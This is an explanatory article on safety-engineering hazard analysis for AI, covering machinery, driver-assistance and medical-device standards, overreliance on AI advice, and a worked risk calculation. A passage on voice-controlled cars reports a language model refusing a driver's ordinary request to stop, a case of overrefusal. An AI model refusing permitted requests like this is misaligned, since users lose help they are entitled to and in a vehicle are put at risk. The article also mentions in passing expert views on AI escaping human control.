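# Separating capability limits from foreseeable misuse in hazard analysis for AI systems

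## Hazards, intended use and foreseeable misuse: the basic distinctions

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, practitioners look for ways a product could hurt someone, trace the causes and choose measures against them, preferably before the product goes on sale. The method was developed for machinery, vehicles and medical equipment, and developers and regulators now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the work involves deciding whether a harm arose because the system, working as built, could not do what the situation required, or because someone used it in a way its makers had not intended. The answer indicates who has to act. A maker can improve a system that falls short, and can often foresee the mistakes people will make with it. When no maker could reasonably guard against a use, the user is responsible for it.

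### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine designers, which engineers usually call ISO 12100. Harm means physical injury or damage to health, such as a finger cut by a paper shredder. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the shredder's turning cutters. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a shredder that very rarely takes off a fingertip may carry more risk than one that often pinches. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. ISO 12100 distinguishes the risk left when the designer has finished from the risk left after the user has added precautions, such as keeping the shredder away from children.

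In ISO's five-step process, the designer determines the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides whether that risk needs reducing, and then removes the hazard or reduces the risk, repeating the process as often as necessary. ISO assumes that a hazard without any protective measure will sooner or later lead to harm, so a clean accident record is not by itself a reason to leave a hazard alone.

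Writers on AI use "harm" more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, counts psychological harm, financial loss and legal liability among the consequences of AI failures.

The limits that the designer sets in the first step include the intended use, which is use in line with the maker's instructions, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines the latter as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Poking at a paper jam with a finger is an example. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), non-binding guidance from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, draws these boundaries more finely. It defines intended use by everything the manufacturer tells buyers, including in the manual, advertising and sales talk. If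 the manufacturer tells them nothing, the intended use is whatever people would generally expect.

In the same document, foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the instructions but is lawful and in good faith. It can be deliberate, as when an owner lifts the head off a running shredder to free a jam. Drafters of a standard should use accident reports, experience with similar products and knowledge of human behaviour to identify it, and should consider whether users will be professionals or laypeople. Abuse is use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate or that the user knows to be unlawful. Manufacturers need not take it into account, except in some fields such as security.

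### Four causes of harm

These definitions, together with one from the car industry, yield four causes of harm. A fault is a state in which an item cannot perform a function that its makers require. For example, the shredder's safety switch sticks, and the cutters keep turning with the head off. A capability limit can cause harm even when no part is broken. ISO 21448, a standard for driver assistance, calls this a functional insufficiency. Suppose the maker fits a sensor that stops the cutters when it detects skin. The sensor meets its specification but does not recognise a finger in a woollen glove. Engineers call the glove a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the limit into dangerous behaviour. Putting a finger in the paper jam is foreseeable misuse. Shredding documents that a court has ordered the user to keep is deliberate abuse.

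| Cause | What happens | AI example | Who usually has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect makes the system depart from its specification | A software bug shows one user's conversation to another | The maker, by repairing it |
| Functional insufficiency (capability limit) | The system works as built but cannot do what the situation requires | A chatbot invents a reduced fare for bereaved passengers | The maker, by improving the system or restricting where it operates |
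| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | People use the system in an unintended but predictable way | A programmer puts generated code into a product without checking it for security holes | The maker first, then the employer and the user |
| Deliberate abuse | Someone knowingly violates the intended use | A fraudster clones a relative's voice to obtain money | The abuser answers for it; the maker must also act where security is at stake |

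The boundaries between the rows are less firm than they look, and each is harder to place for AI than for a shredder. A failure counts as a fault only if somebody has written down what the system must do, and nobody writes a specification listing which questions a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) must answer truthfully. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, which covers both faults and capability limits. The two need different remedies, however. A programmer can find a bug and remove it. Developers have made errors like the invented fare rarer but have not eliminated them, and Bengio and colleagues found no combination of methods that makes systems reliable enough for critical fields.

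Advertising can also make it harder to separate intended use from misuse. CEN and CENELEC hold that advertising helps to determine a product's intended use. On that view, if a company advertises a chatbot as an assistant for any task, a person who asks it about a rash is arguably using it as intended, even if the small print advises against it.

A use can be both unlawful and predictable. Voice-cloning fraud is unlawful, which makes it abuse under the European guidance, but any developer of voice software can foresee it. The guidance allows manufacturers to ignore most abuse, with an exception for security. Much AI abuse seems to belong in that exception.

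### The order of protective measures

ISO ranks the measures a designer can take against a hazard. The first is inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the machine itself, for example by making a shredder's slot too narrow for a finger. The second is safeguarding, which deals with hazards that the designer cannot reasonably remove. An interlock that cuts the power when someone lifts the shredder's head is a safeguard, and IDEC, a manufacturer of safety devices, lists emergency stops as a complementary measure at the same step. The third is information for use (warnings, symbols and the handbook), which addresses the risk that remains after the first two. The user then adds measures such as training, supervision or protective equipment.

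The measures are ranked this way because, according to ISO, those taken at the design stage are usually more effective than those that depend on the user. ISO also tells designers to put safety first, then the machine's function, then its ease of use, and then its cost. It adds that an acceptable design can stop being justifiable once technology allows an equivalent with lower risk. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), still includes foreseeable misuse in hazard identification, and its table of contents still lists the three-step method.

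This procedure makes the manufacturer the first party responsible for foreseeable misuse. The designer starts by including such misuse in the limits of the machine, so every later step applies to it too. If a manufacturer knows that owners poke at paper jams, it must consider whether a narrower slot would make the poking harmless, or a reverse button would make it unnecessary, before relying on a warning sticker. The sticker addresses the risk that remains after any design changes, and the owner takes on whatever risk is left after that.

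ISO wrote the ranking for machines with moving parts, and how strongly it applies to software is debatable. Some evidence suggests that warnings are weak for software too. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which labels on AI-generated videos raised viewers' rate of correct identification from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. Those labels were meant to protect viewers from deception by others, not to steer users away from mistakes, but both kinds of warning depend on people noticing them and acting on them.

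### Overreliance

Most of the foreseeable misuse that concerns AI developers is overreliance, which means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both accepting a wrong output and handing over a decision that the person should have kept as overreliance. They treat it as a behaviour, usually unintentional, and distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. A user who doubts a chatbot may still copy its answer to save time. In the paper's example, a programmer accepts generated code with security holes, perhaps despite having the expertise to spot them.

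The opposite error is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that definition, a person who accepts all advice from a system that is nearly always right gets good results but does not rely on it appropriately, and this becomes apparent only when the system errs.

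Overreliance therefore combines the two middle rows of the table, because the harm requires both a capability limit and a user who relies on the system at that limit. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, separated these two factors in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants worked on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting first answer is wrong. Some worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). They consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, with the same access to the chatbot in both cases, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower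 when it was wrong.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which the model was usually wrong on the questions asked. Accuracy was 27% without the model and 9% with it, and some people who would have answered correctly on their own asked the model and got the answer wrong. This weakens the objection that participants in the earlier experiment were sensibly delegating to a tool that usually works. The objection keeps some force because participants in the second experiment may have brought expectations from better chatbots. Real users are in the same position when they move from a subject the system handles well to one it handles badly, with nothing on the screen to mark the change.

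Asking users to be more careful helps only up to a point. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half received a small cash bonus for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Few chatbot users have these incentives and feedback, and even with them, participants did not reject most of the faulty advice. The tasks were short puzzles with little at stake, and a doctor or an engineer may check more carefully. In a trial with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

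Designers can change how much work a correction takes. Ibrahim and colleagues name other causes that lie with the maker: a confident tone that stays the same when the content is false, a tendency to agree with the user, and an interface that never slows anyone down. Measures against these belong to the first two steps of ISO's ranking, while the published notice for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, belongs to the third. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, records that Microsoft uses this notice to warn customers about overreliance, with the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output. A company that issues such a warning has foreseen the misuse, and on ISO's reasoning it should be able to show what it tried before the warning.

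### Two ambiguous terms

"Misuse" means different things in safety engineering and AI policy. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a much-cited paper on how people work with automatic systems, uses the word for overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Safety engineers likewise think first of the hurried or mistaken user. In AI policy, the word usually implies malice. Bengio and colleagues use it for cases where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, which they also call "malicious use". A developer who reports having "addressed misuse" may therefore have blocked requests for malware but done nothing to protect the inattentive programmer.

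Bengio and colleagues divide risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are cases in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and include effects on jobs. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the classes can overlap and do not claim to cover everything.

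Malicious use corresponds to deliberate abuse, and malfunctions include both faults and capability limits. Honest but mistaken use has no class of its own. Bengio and colleagues mention users' uncritical trust in confident-sounding answers under malfunctions. They place automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it, under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy. The report therefore covers overreliance in two places, neither of which is organised around what a maker should do about it.

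*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report that preceded the series, was closer to product safety than the 2026 edition. Its section on "product functionality issues" covered harm from confusion about what a system can do, which can lead to overreliance, and listed overstated capabilities as a type of failure alongside engineering errors. The corresponding section of the 2026 edition is about reliability.

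"Capability limit" is also ambiguous because the same limit can be a hazard or a protection. A chatbot that gets its chemistry wrong endangers someone who asks which cleaning products are safe to mix, but it also hinders someone who wants to make a poison. Safety arguments for advanced AI sometimes rest on such protective limits. The interim report recorded broad agreement among experts that the systems of 2024 posed no significant risk of escaping human control because their capabilities were too limited, and Bengio and colleagues still gave the same reason in February 2026. This protection lasts only as long as the limit. A developer who corrects the chatbot's chemistry to protect people using cleaning products also makes it more useful to poisoners, and then needs another safeguard against them.

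## Driver assistance: how ISO 21448 separates insufficiency from misuse

The car industry has one standard for faults, ISO 26262, and another for capability limits, ISO 21448. The older standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers who apply it assume that the car will be safe as long as every part meets its specification. That assumption is reasonable for a brake light, but it fails for an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The system does this because its software is not accurate enough at telling signs from vehicles, even though no part of the car has broken.

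ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses such cases. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of their surroundings, from emergency braking to fully driverless cars. It does not cover airbags or stability control, for which the industry already has trusted test methods.

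ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could count as a kind of fault, since a poor specification is a mistake made during development. It keeps the two apart because they need different measures. Engineers can look for faults by comparing the car with its specification, but to look for insufficiencies they have to judge whether the specification and the technology are good enough for real roads. ISO adds that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

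### From insufficiency to harm

Under ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The car then behaves hazardously, for example by braking without reason. If the surroundings make that behaviour dangerous, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, the result is a hazardous event. Harm follows only if the people involved fail to bring the event under control. The standard treats the hazard created by the car's own behaviour as the source of the harm, and the surroundings and the failure to regain control as contributing factors.

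The insufficiency can be in the specification or in performance. An insufficiency of specification means that the developers asked for the wrong thing or left something out. ISO gives the example of cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because nobody fully specified the distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, illustrate both with the software that detects obstacles. The specification is insufficient if engineers choose a detection range too short for the roads on which the car will drive, and performance is insufficient if the software misses too many obstacles within that range.

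Specification problems and performance problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. A company that knows its detector performs poorly at night and still offers the function at night arguably has both.

Analysts work backwards from hazardous behaviour to its causes. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, analysts first list the hazardous behaviours the car might show and drop those that cause no harm or are generally controllable. For the rest, they set a criterion for acceptable risk, then search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce those behaviours.

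*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the first step for reducing severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions and ignoring how often the dangerous situation arises. A rare scrape and a common fatal collision are therefore put through the same test. However, ignoring frequency errs on the side of caution, since no hazard is excluded merely for being rare.

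### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the car follows another on a clear day | Area 4: an odd road layout that the car would handle well |
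| Hazardous | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and test drivers have recorded it | Area 3: an unusual trailer would confuse the camera, but nobody has met one |

Developers try to shrink the hazardous areas. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they must reduce the probability that known hazardous scenarios cause hazardous behaviour, and reduce it to an acceptable level for unknown ones. Engineers can test area 2 directly by recreating known scenarios such as low sun. For area 3, Betschinske and colleagues list exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests, which expose the car to enough traffic for unknown scenarios to occur.

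ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* similarly describes the goal as a function that behaves safely in known scenarios and a car that is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. This goal is probabilistic, so a crash that nobody had imagined is still possible even after a developer has done everything the standard requires.

Misuse fits awkwardly into this grid because developers must look for hazardous scenarios they do not know about, but are responsible for scenarios involving misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The 2022 edition narrows this difference by adding a clause on monitoring cars after sale. Once a manufacturer learns from owners' reports that people use a function in an unexpected way, it can hardly claim that such use is unforeseeable.

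### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO 21448, like the machinery standard, defines misuse as use that the maker did not intend. It excludes deliberate alterations and any use meant to do harm, and it distinguishes direct from indirect misuse by where each occurs in the causal chain.

Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. The driver's act is a triggering condition, or part of one, as fog or low sun might be.

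Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour but makes the consequences worse. ISO's main example concerns Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to intervene. A driver who falls asleep does not cause the car to steer wrongly, but will not correct it when it does. Unbuckling a seat belt in a moving automated car is also indirect misuse, because an accident would injure the passenger more severely. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) adds fatigue, mobile phones, monotonous roads and overreliance to the examples.

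One way to tell direct misuse from indirect misuse is to imagine that the car makes no errors within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. The sleeping driver then arrives safely. The driver who uses the motorway function in town may still run the stop sign, because the car is outside that domain. By this test, most overreliance on AI resembles indirect misuse. For example, a programmer who accepts insecure code without reading it is like the sleeping driver.

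The standard still attributes part of the sleeping driver's case to the system, because it counts the inability to prevent indirect misuse, or to detect and mitigate it, as a functional insufficiency. Its example is a Level 2 car with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and a second triggering condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention. The crash then involves two insufficiencies and one misuse. US investigators faced much the same mixture in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

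When a driver is inattentive, the camera fails to detect it and the car crashes, ISO 21448 gives no rule for dividing the crash between misuse and insufficiency. The driver's inattention is misuse whether or not the camera detects it, and the camera's failure is an insufficiency even though the driver should have been awake.

### How the scope changed between 2019 and 2022

An earlier version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), defined SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies "or by reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons". The 2022 edition's definition drops those words and covers only hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, but a separate sentence keeps reasonably foreseeable misuse within the standard's scope.

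The change in wording affects how an engineer reasons about a crash. Under the 2019 wording, an analyst could record misuse as the cause and stop. Under the 2022 definitions, direct misuse is a trigger that the system could not handle, and indirect misuse is a lapse that the system did not prevent or catch. Both direct the analyst to something the manufacturer might change.

ISO did not carry this through completely. A table in the introduction to the 2022 edition still lists foreseeable misuse as a separate cause of hazardous events, under external factors. The same table lists user confusion and inattentiveness under the system, as results of poor interface design. An analyst could therefore assign a driver's inattention to either row.

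The new definition also does not mean that the manufacturer is to blame whenever a driver misuses a car. No camera will detect every lapse of attention, so every driver-monitoring system has an insufficiency in this sense. If the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion, the manufacturer may sell the car despite that insufficiency.

ISO also changed what the standard excludes. The 2019 version excluded "feature abuse", which meant intentionally altering how the system operates. Rewiring the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel would be an example. The 2022 edition excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". These apparently include climbing into the back seat while the car drives itself, even if the driver hasn't altered the system.

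The new wording is harder to apply. ISO classes switching on a function outside the conditions given in the manual as direct misuse, even if the driver has read the manual. A driver who has read it is deliberately violating the intended use, and the manufacturer has to analyse that misuse unless the violation is clear enough to count as abuse. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026 with the same scope text.

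When the risk is too high, the developer has to change the function and run the analysis again. Clause 8.3 lists four kinds of measure, here with illustrative examples:

- System modification, such as adding radar to a camera that low sun can blind.
- Functional restrictions, such as a lower top speed or no activation in fog.
- Handing over authority, which means returning control to the driver in time.
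- Addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse, for instance with a camera that watches the driver's eyes, or a block on activation away from motorways.

A separate measure for misuse makes sense because the other three do not fully address it. Handing over authority to the driver can depend on this measure, since a warning tone and five seconds' notice help a sleeping driver much less than one who is watching the road.

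### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A Level 2 system meets a certain triggering condition once every 100 hours on average. It mishandles 2% of these encounters. An attentive driver fails to recover in 5% of the mishandled cases and an inattentive driver in 40%. Drivers are inattentive 30% of the time.

The system behaves hazardously 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 times an hour. The average chance that the driver fails to recover is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155. Multiplying the two gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ uncontrolled events an hour, or one in about 32,000 hours of driving. The table shows how this rate changes when the system or the drivers change.

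| Case | Share of encounters mishandled | Share of time inattentive | Uncontrolled events per hour | Hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 30% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |
| Perception ten times better | 0.2% | 30% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 320,000 |
| Perception ten times better, drivers relax | 0.2% | 90% | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 137,000 |
| Perception twice as good, drivers relax | 1% | 90% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 27,000 |
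| Original perception, drivers always attentive | 2% | 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |

Tenfold better perception makes the system ten times safer only if drivers stay as attentive as before. If they respond by paying less attention, more than half of the improvement in hours per event disappears. When perception is only twice as good, the same change in behaviour makes the improved car slightly more dangerous than the original, which a developer who measures only perception would miss.

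At the starting point, the system has mishandled the situation in all of the uncontrolled events, and the driver is inattentive in 77% of them. These figures add up to more than 100% because each event needs both a mistake by the system and a driver who fails to recover. A manufacturer might cite the driver's inattention in its defence, and an injured person's lawyer might cite the system's mistakes in reply. Blame cannot be assigned from these figures alone, because the rate is a product of factors and halving any one of them halves the result. Deciding which factor somebody ought to have reduced takes a further judgement about what each party could reasonably have done.

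Betschinske and colleagues show that the calculations in ISO 21448 have the same form. The rate of hazardous behaviour is the frequency of the trigger multiplied by the chance that the system mishandles it. To get the rate of harm, engineers multiply this by the chances that the circumstances are dangerous, that nobody regains control and that the outcome is severe enough to count. The invented example leaves out the factors for circumstances and severity.

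The same formulas determine how much testing a car needs. To show at the 5% significance level that an hourly event rate is below some limit, a team must drive for about three divided by that limit (more exactly, −ln 0.05 divided by the limit) hours without a single event. For a limit of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ uncontrolled events an hour, that is about 97,000 hours. The team can shorten the test by counting hazardous behaviour instead and allowing for drivers who recover. Using 0.155 as the average rate at which drivers fail to recover, the limit for hazardous behaviour is 0.0002 an hour and the test takes about 15,000 hours.

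That saving depends on an estimate of misuse. If drivers turn out to be inattentive 90% of the time, the team should have driven about 35,000 hours. Overestimating drivers' attention therefore makes a system look adequately tested when it is not.

Betschinske and colleagues also warn that the factors may depend on one another, which simple multiplication does not account for. A long night drive might cause camera errors and tire the driver at the same time. If 60% of drivers were inattentive when the trigger occurred, the starting rate in the example would rise from 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, even if average inattention over the whole trip stayed at 30%.

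### Applying the scheme to AI components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to the AI elements of a car, applying the methods of ISO 26262 to their malfunctions and those of ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI unrelated to perceiving the road, such as software that tunes an engine. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because AI has too many uses in cars and changes too quickly, so developers must instead argue, with evidence, that their particular system is safe.

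ISO/PAS 8800 helps less with separating insufficiency from misuse. It leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle, and its only heading that mentions misuse concerns guidance and prevention once the car is in use. A team developing a perception model can therefore follow the specification closely and still rely on someone else to have considered the driver. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026.

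Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed a more exact account of how AI errors become dangerous. They start from the idea that single errors often do not matter. If a detector misses an obstacle in one camera image and finds it in the next, the car can brake slightly harder and stop in time, but if the detector misses it for two seconds, the car may hit it. Their error model, STEAM, therefore describes patterns over time, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach.

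The accompanying method, MoSAFE, begins with a simple model of the car and the road. Engineers interrupt the braking in this model and find which interruptions lead to a collision. They then work backwards through the design to find the sequences of errors in each component that would cause those interruptions. From this they derive a limit on how often each error pattern may occur, which becomes a requirement for the AI component. This limit is much more useful to a developer than an average accuracy figure, because two detectors with the same average can differ greatly in how long their errors last.

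Czarnecki and Kuwajima exclude foreseeable misuse from their paper. This may not matter much for a driverless car, but for a Level 2 system their method provides only the 2% figure in the worked example and does not provide the 5% or the 40%.

*When and How Severely* (2026) also focuses on insufficiency. It applies ISO 21448 to driving models that combine vision, language and action, and measures how sensor noise disturbs their planned path. A single noise limit was needlessly strict in four of six scenarios. The paper recommends a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures, because two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks.

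Researchers have studied driver misuse separately, often in simulators. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) starts from drivers who misunderstand what the system is doing and tests an interface meant to make the system's state unambiguous. This treats misuse as partly a design problem, consistent with the 2022 definitions.

Insufficiency and misuse occur together in a case from *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In this case, the car is on a similar-looking road next to a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway. The car offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

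Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The highest-rated hazards require the strictest development process, and the lowest-rated require only ordinary quality management. The engineers gave the unintended activation the lowest rating and recorded it as not relevant to safety, because the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is meant to be used. Under ISO 21448, the same scenario required further analysis because it could cause injury and was not always controllable.

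ISO counts activation outside the permitted conditions as direct misuse, regardless of any location check in the car. But the driver only accepted what the car offered, and most people would assume that the car had checked its location. Abbaspour and colleagues trace the hazard to a flaw in what the perception software had learned, and they set requirements for the software. That seems right, because calling the driver's acceptance misuse would be defensible under ISO's definition but would not help the manufacturer prevent the next crash.

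Their requirements show how much a safety case can still depend on people and luck. One requirement allows one false judgement about the road every ten hours of driving, or every 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The example target for the whole system is one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, at most one false judgement in a thousand can lead to an undesired event, and drivers would have to prevent many of the others from doing so. Abbaspour and colleagues present the figures as a proof of concept and would tighten them if tests showed too much risk.

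### Language models in vehicles

Language models make the scheme even harder to apply because the car maker usually did not build them. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examine proposals to let drivers control a car by speaking to it. They distinguish "upstream" problems, which arise in the general-purpose model an AI company trained, from "downstream" problems, which arise when a manufacturer puts that model into a particular vehicle.

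Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and a language model selects a script that controls the car. They read 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and repeated the test with four models. No car moved during the test. They offer the results as proof that certain failures can happen, and do not estimate how often they would.

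The first problem was delay. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fastest and oldest model, took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to action, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres. Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which works through a problem before answering, took an average of 17.5 seconds for the language model's part alone, and once took 103 seconds. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures will soon be out of date. The delay is a straightforward performance insufficiency, which ISO 21448 handles well.

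Other failures are harder to classify as insufficiency or misuse. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the transcription program returned nothing for a command to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure their accuracy because the rule is crude enough to answer "Please speed up" with a lane change.

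Under ISO 21448, the refusal to stop was an insufficiency, and the triggering condition was an ordinary polite request. Nothing had broken, and asking a car to stop is clearly intended use rather than misuse. Feakins and colleagues connect the refusal with overrefusal, the tendency of models to decline harmless requests. AI companies train models to decline harmful requests to protect against deliberate abuse, and that training probably created this insufficiency.

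An engineer might well have overlooked that trigger. A search for triggering conditions usually covers weather, road signs, sensor limits and the like, which are numerous but familiar. A language model, however, can receive any sentence a passenger might say, and small differences in wording can change its response. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as agreement with human values and with what people expect the system to do. They note that value alignment gets only a few short sections in the specification.

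The measures of clause 8.3 are also harder to use. A manufacturer can retrain its own detector when it finds a weakness, but it has little control over how another company's language model is trained and often cannot inspect the result. It can instead choose a different model, restrict what the model may control, add written instructions or monitor the output for dangerous commands. Feakins and colleagues included such a monitor in their safety argument but marked that part as incomplete because they could not establish how it would work.

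## Medical devices: use errors, abnormal use and reliance on AI advice

Makers of medical devices divide misuse into finer categories than car makers do, but the two standards they use divide it differently. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, sets out a process for managing all the risks of a device, including software that is itself a device. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020), usually called IEC 62366-1, covers only the risks that arise from how people operate a device. It deals with usability engineering, which means designing and testing devices so that people can use them safely. Both standards matter for AI in medicine because most of these systems give advice, which can cause harm only through the person who receives it.

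### Normal and abnormal use

IEC 62366-1 divides use into normal and abnormal. Normal use consists of correct use and use error, which is an act or omission that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. A nurse who enters a laboratory value in mmol/l when the device requires mg/dl commits a use error but is still using the device normally. An earlier edition classified this error differently depending on whether the nurse didn't look properly or didn't know the difference between the units. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the current edition dropped such distinctions partly because people kept arguing over which category applied.

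Use errors count as normal use because they can often indicate flaws in the design of the interface, as IEC states in a 2020 amendment. The maker therefore has to list the situations in which a use error could cause harm, watch representative users work through them, and find the root cause of each error or near miss that could be dangerous. The maker's own clinical staff can stand in for nurses in early tests, but IEC's example of a final test uses practising intensive care nurses. The remedies follow the same order as for machinery, with user training added to the last step.

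Use is abnormal only if the user deliberately acts or fails to act, the behaviour violates normal use, and the maker has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the user interface. IEC's examples are recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute adds the example of a hospital technician who finds a respirator's alarms distracting and switches them off.

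The third condition makes the classification depend on the maker as well as the user. If the maker could reasonably replace the off switch with a button that silences the alarms for two minutes, the technician's act is not yet abnormal use, and the maker still has to deal with it. The Johner Institute finds this condition puzzling, but without it a maker could class every ignored warning as abnormal use and do nothing more.

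American and international definitions of "abnormal use" also differ. Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* points out that the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance reserves the term for abuse and sabotage, whereas IEC's definition is much broader. Usability testing for the American market might therefore cover a technician who deliberately skips a check to save time, while testing for other markets might not.

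### The gap between the two standards

ISO 14971 has no category of abnormal use. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in nearly the same words as the machinery standard, and adds that the misuse can be intentional or unintentional, by laypeople or professionals. The classification therefore depends on whether the maker could have predicted the behaviour, not on the user's intention.

The nurse's mistake with units is both a use error and foreseeable misuse, so both standards apply to it. In another of the Johner Institute's examples, a patient shares a blood-testing lancet with relatives, against the instructions. IEC 62366-1 does not require the maker to address this because it is a deliberate violation of normal use, but ISO 14971 does because sharing is predictable. Neither standard requires the maker to consider a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental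 neurosurgery, because the maker could not reasonably have foreseen that use.

A company can use usability engineering under IEC 62366-1 to identify abnormal use, but that process does not extend to assessing or reducing the risk. ISO 14971 does cover foreseeable abnormal use. However, as Agarwal (2023) explains in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, companies commonly follow IEC 62366-1 to meet ISO 14971's requirement on misuse, so they may note a foreseeable abnormal use and never analyse it. Agarwal's example is surgical mesh. The FDA had warned that surgeons were increasingly using mesh in breast operations, although it had not cleared or approved any mesh for that purpose. These surgeons meant no harm and were exercising professional judgement, which the FDA does not regulate. They were still misusing the mesh as ISO 14971 defines misuse, and its makers had to consider the risk.

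The Johner Institute suggests that anything that has happened once is reasonably foreseeable. Under this strict test, the neurosurgeon's use of the scalpel would become foreseeable with the first report of it. The test gives makers a reason to read complaints carefully, but it also gives unscrupulous makers an incentive to ignore them. Agarwal adds that behaviour that is predictable in one country may not be in another, which makes a single analysis for all markets difficult.

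### Classifying an AI diagnostic aid

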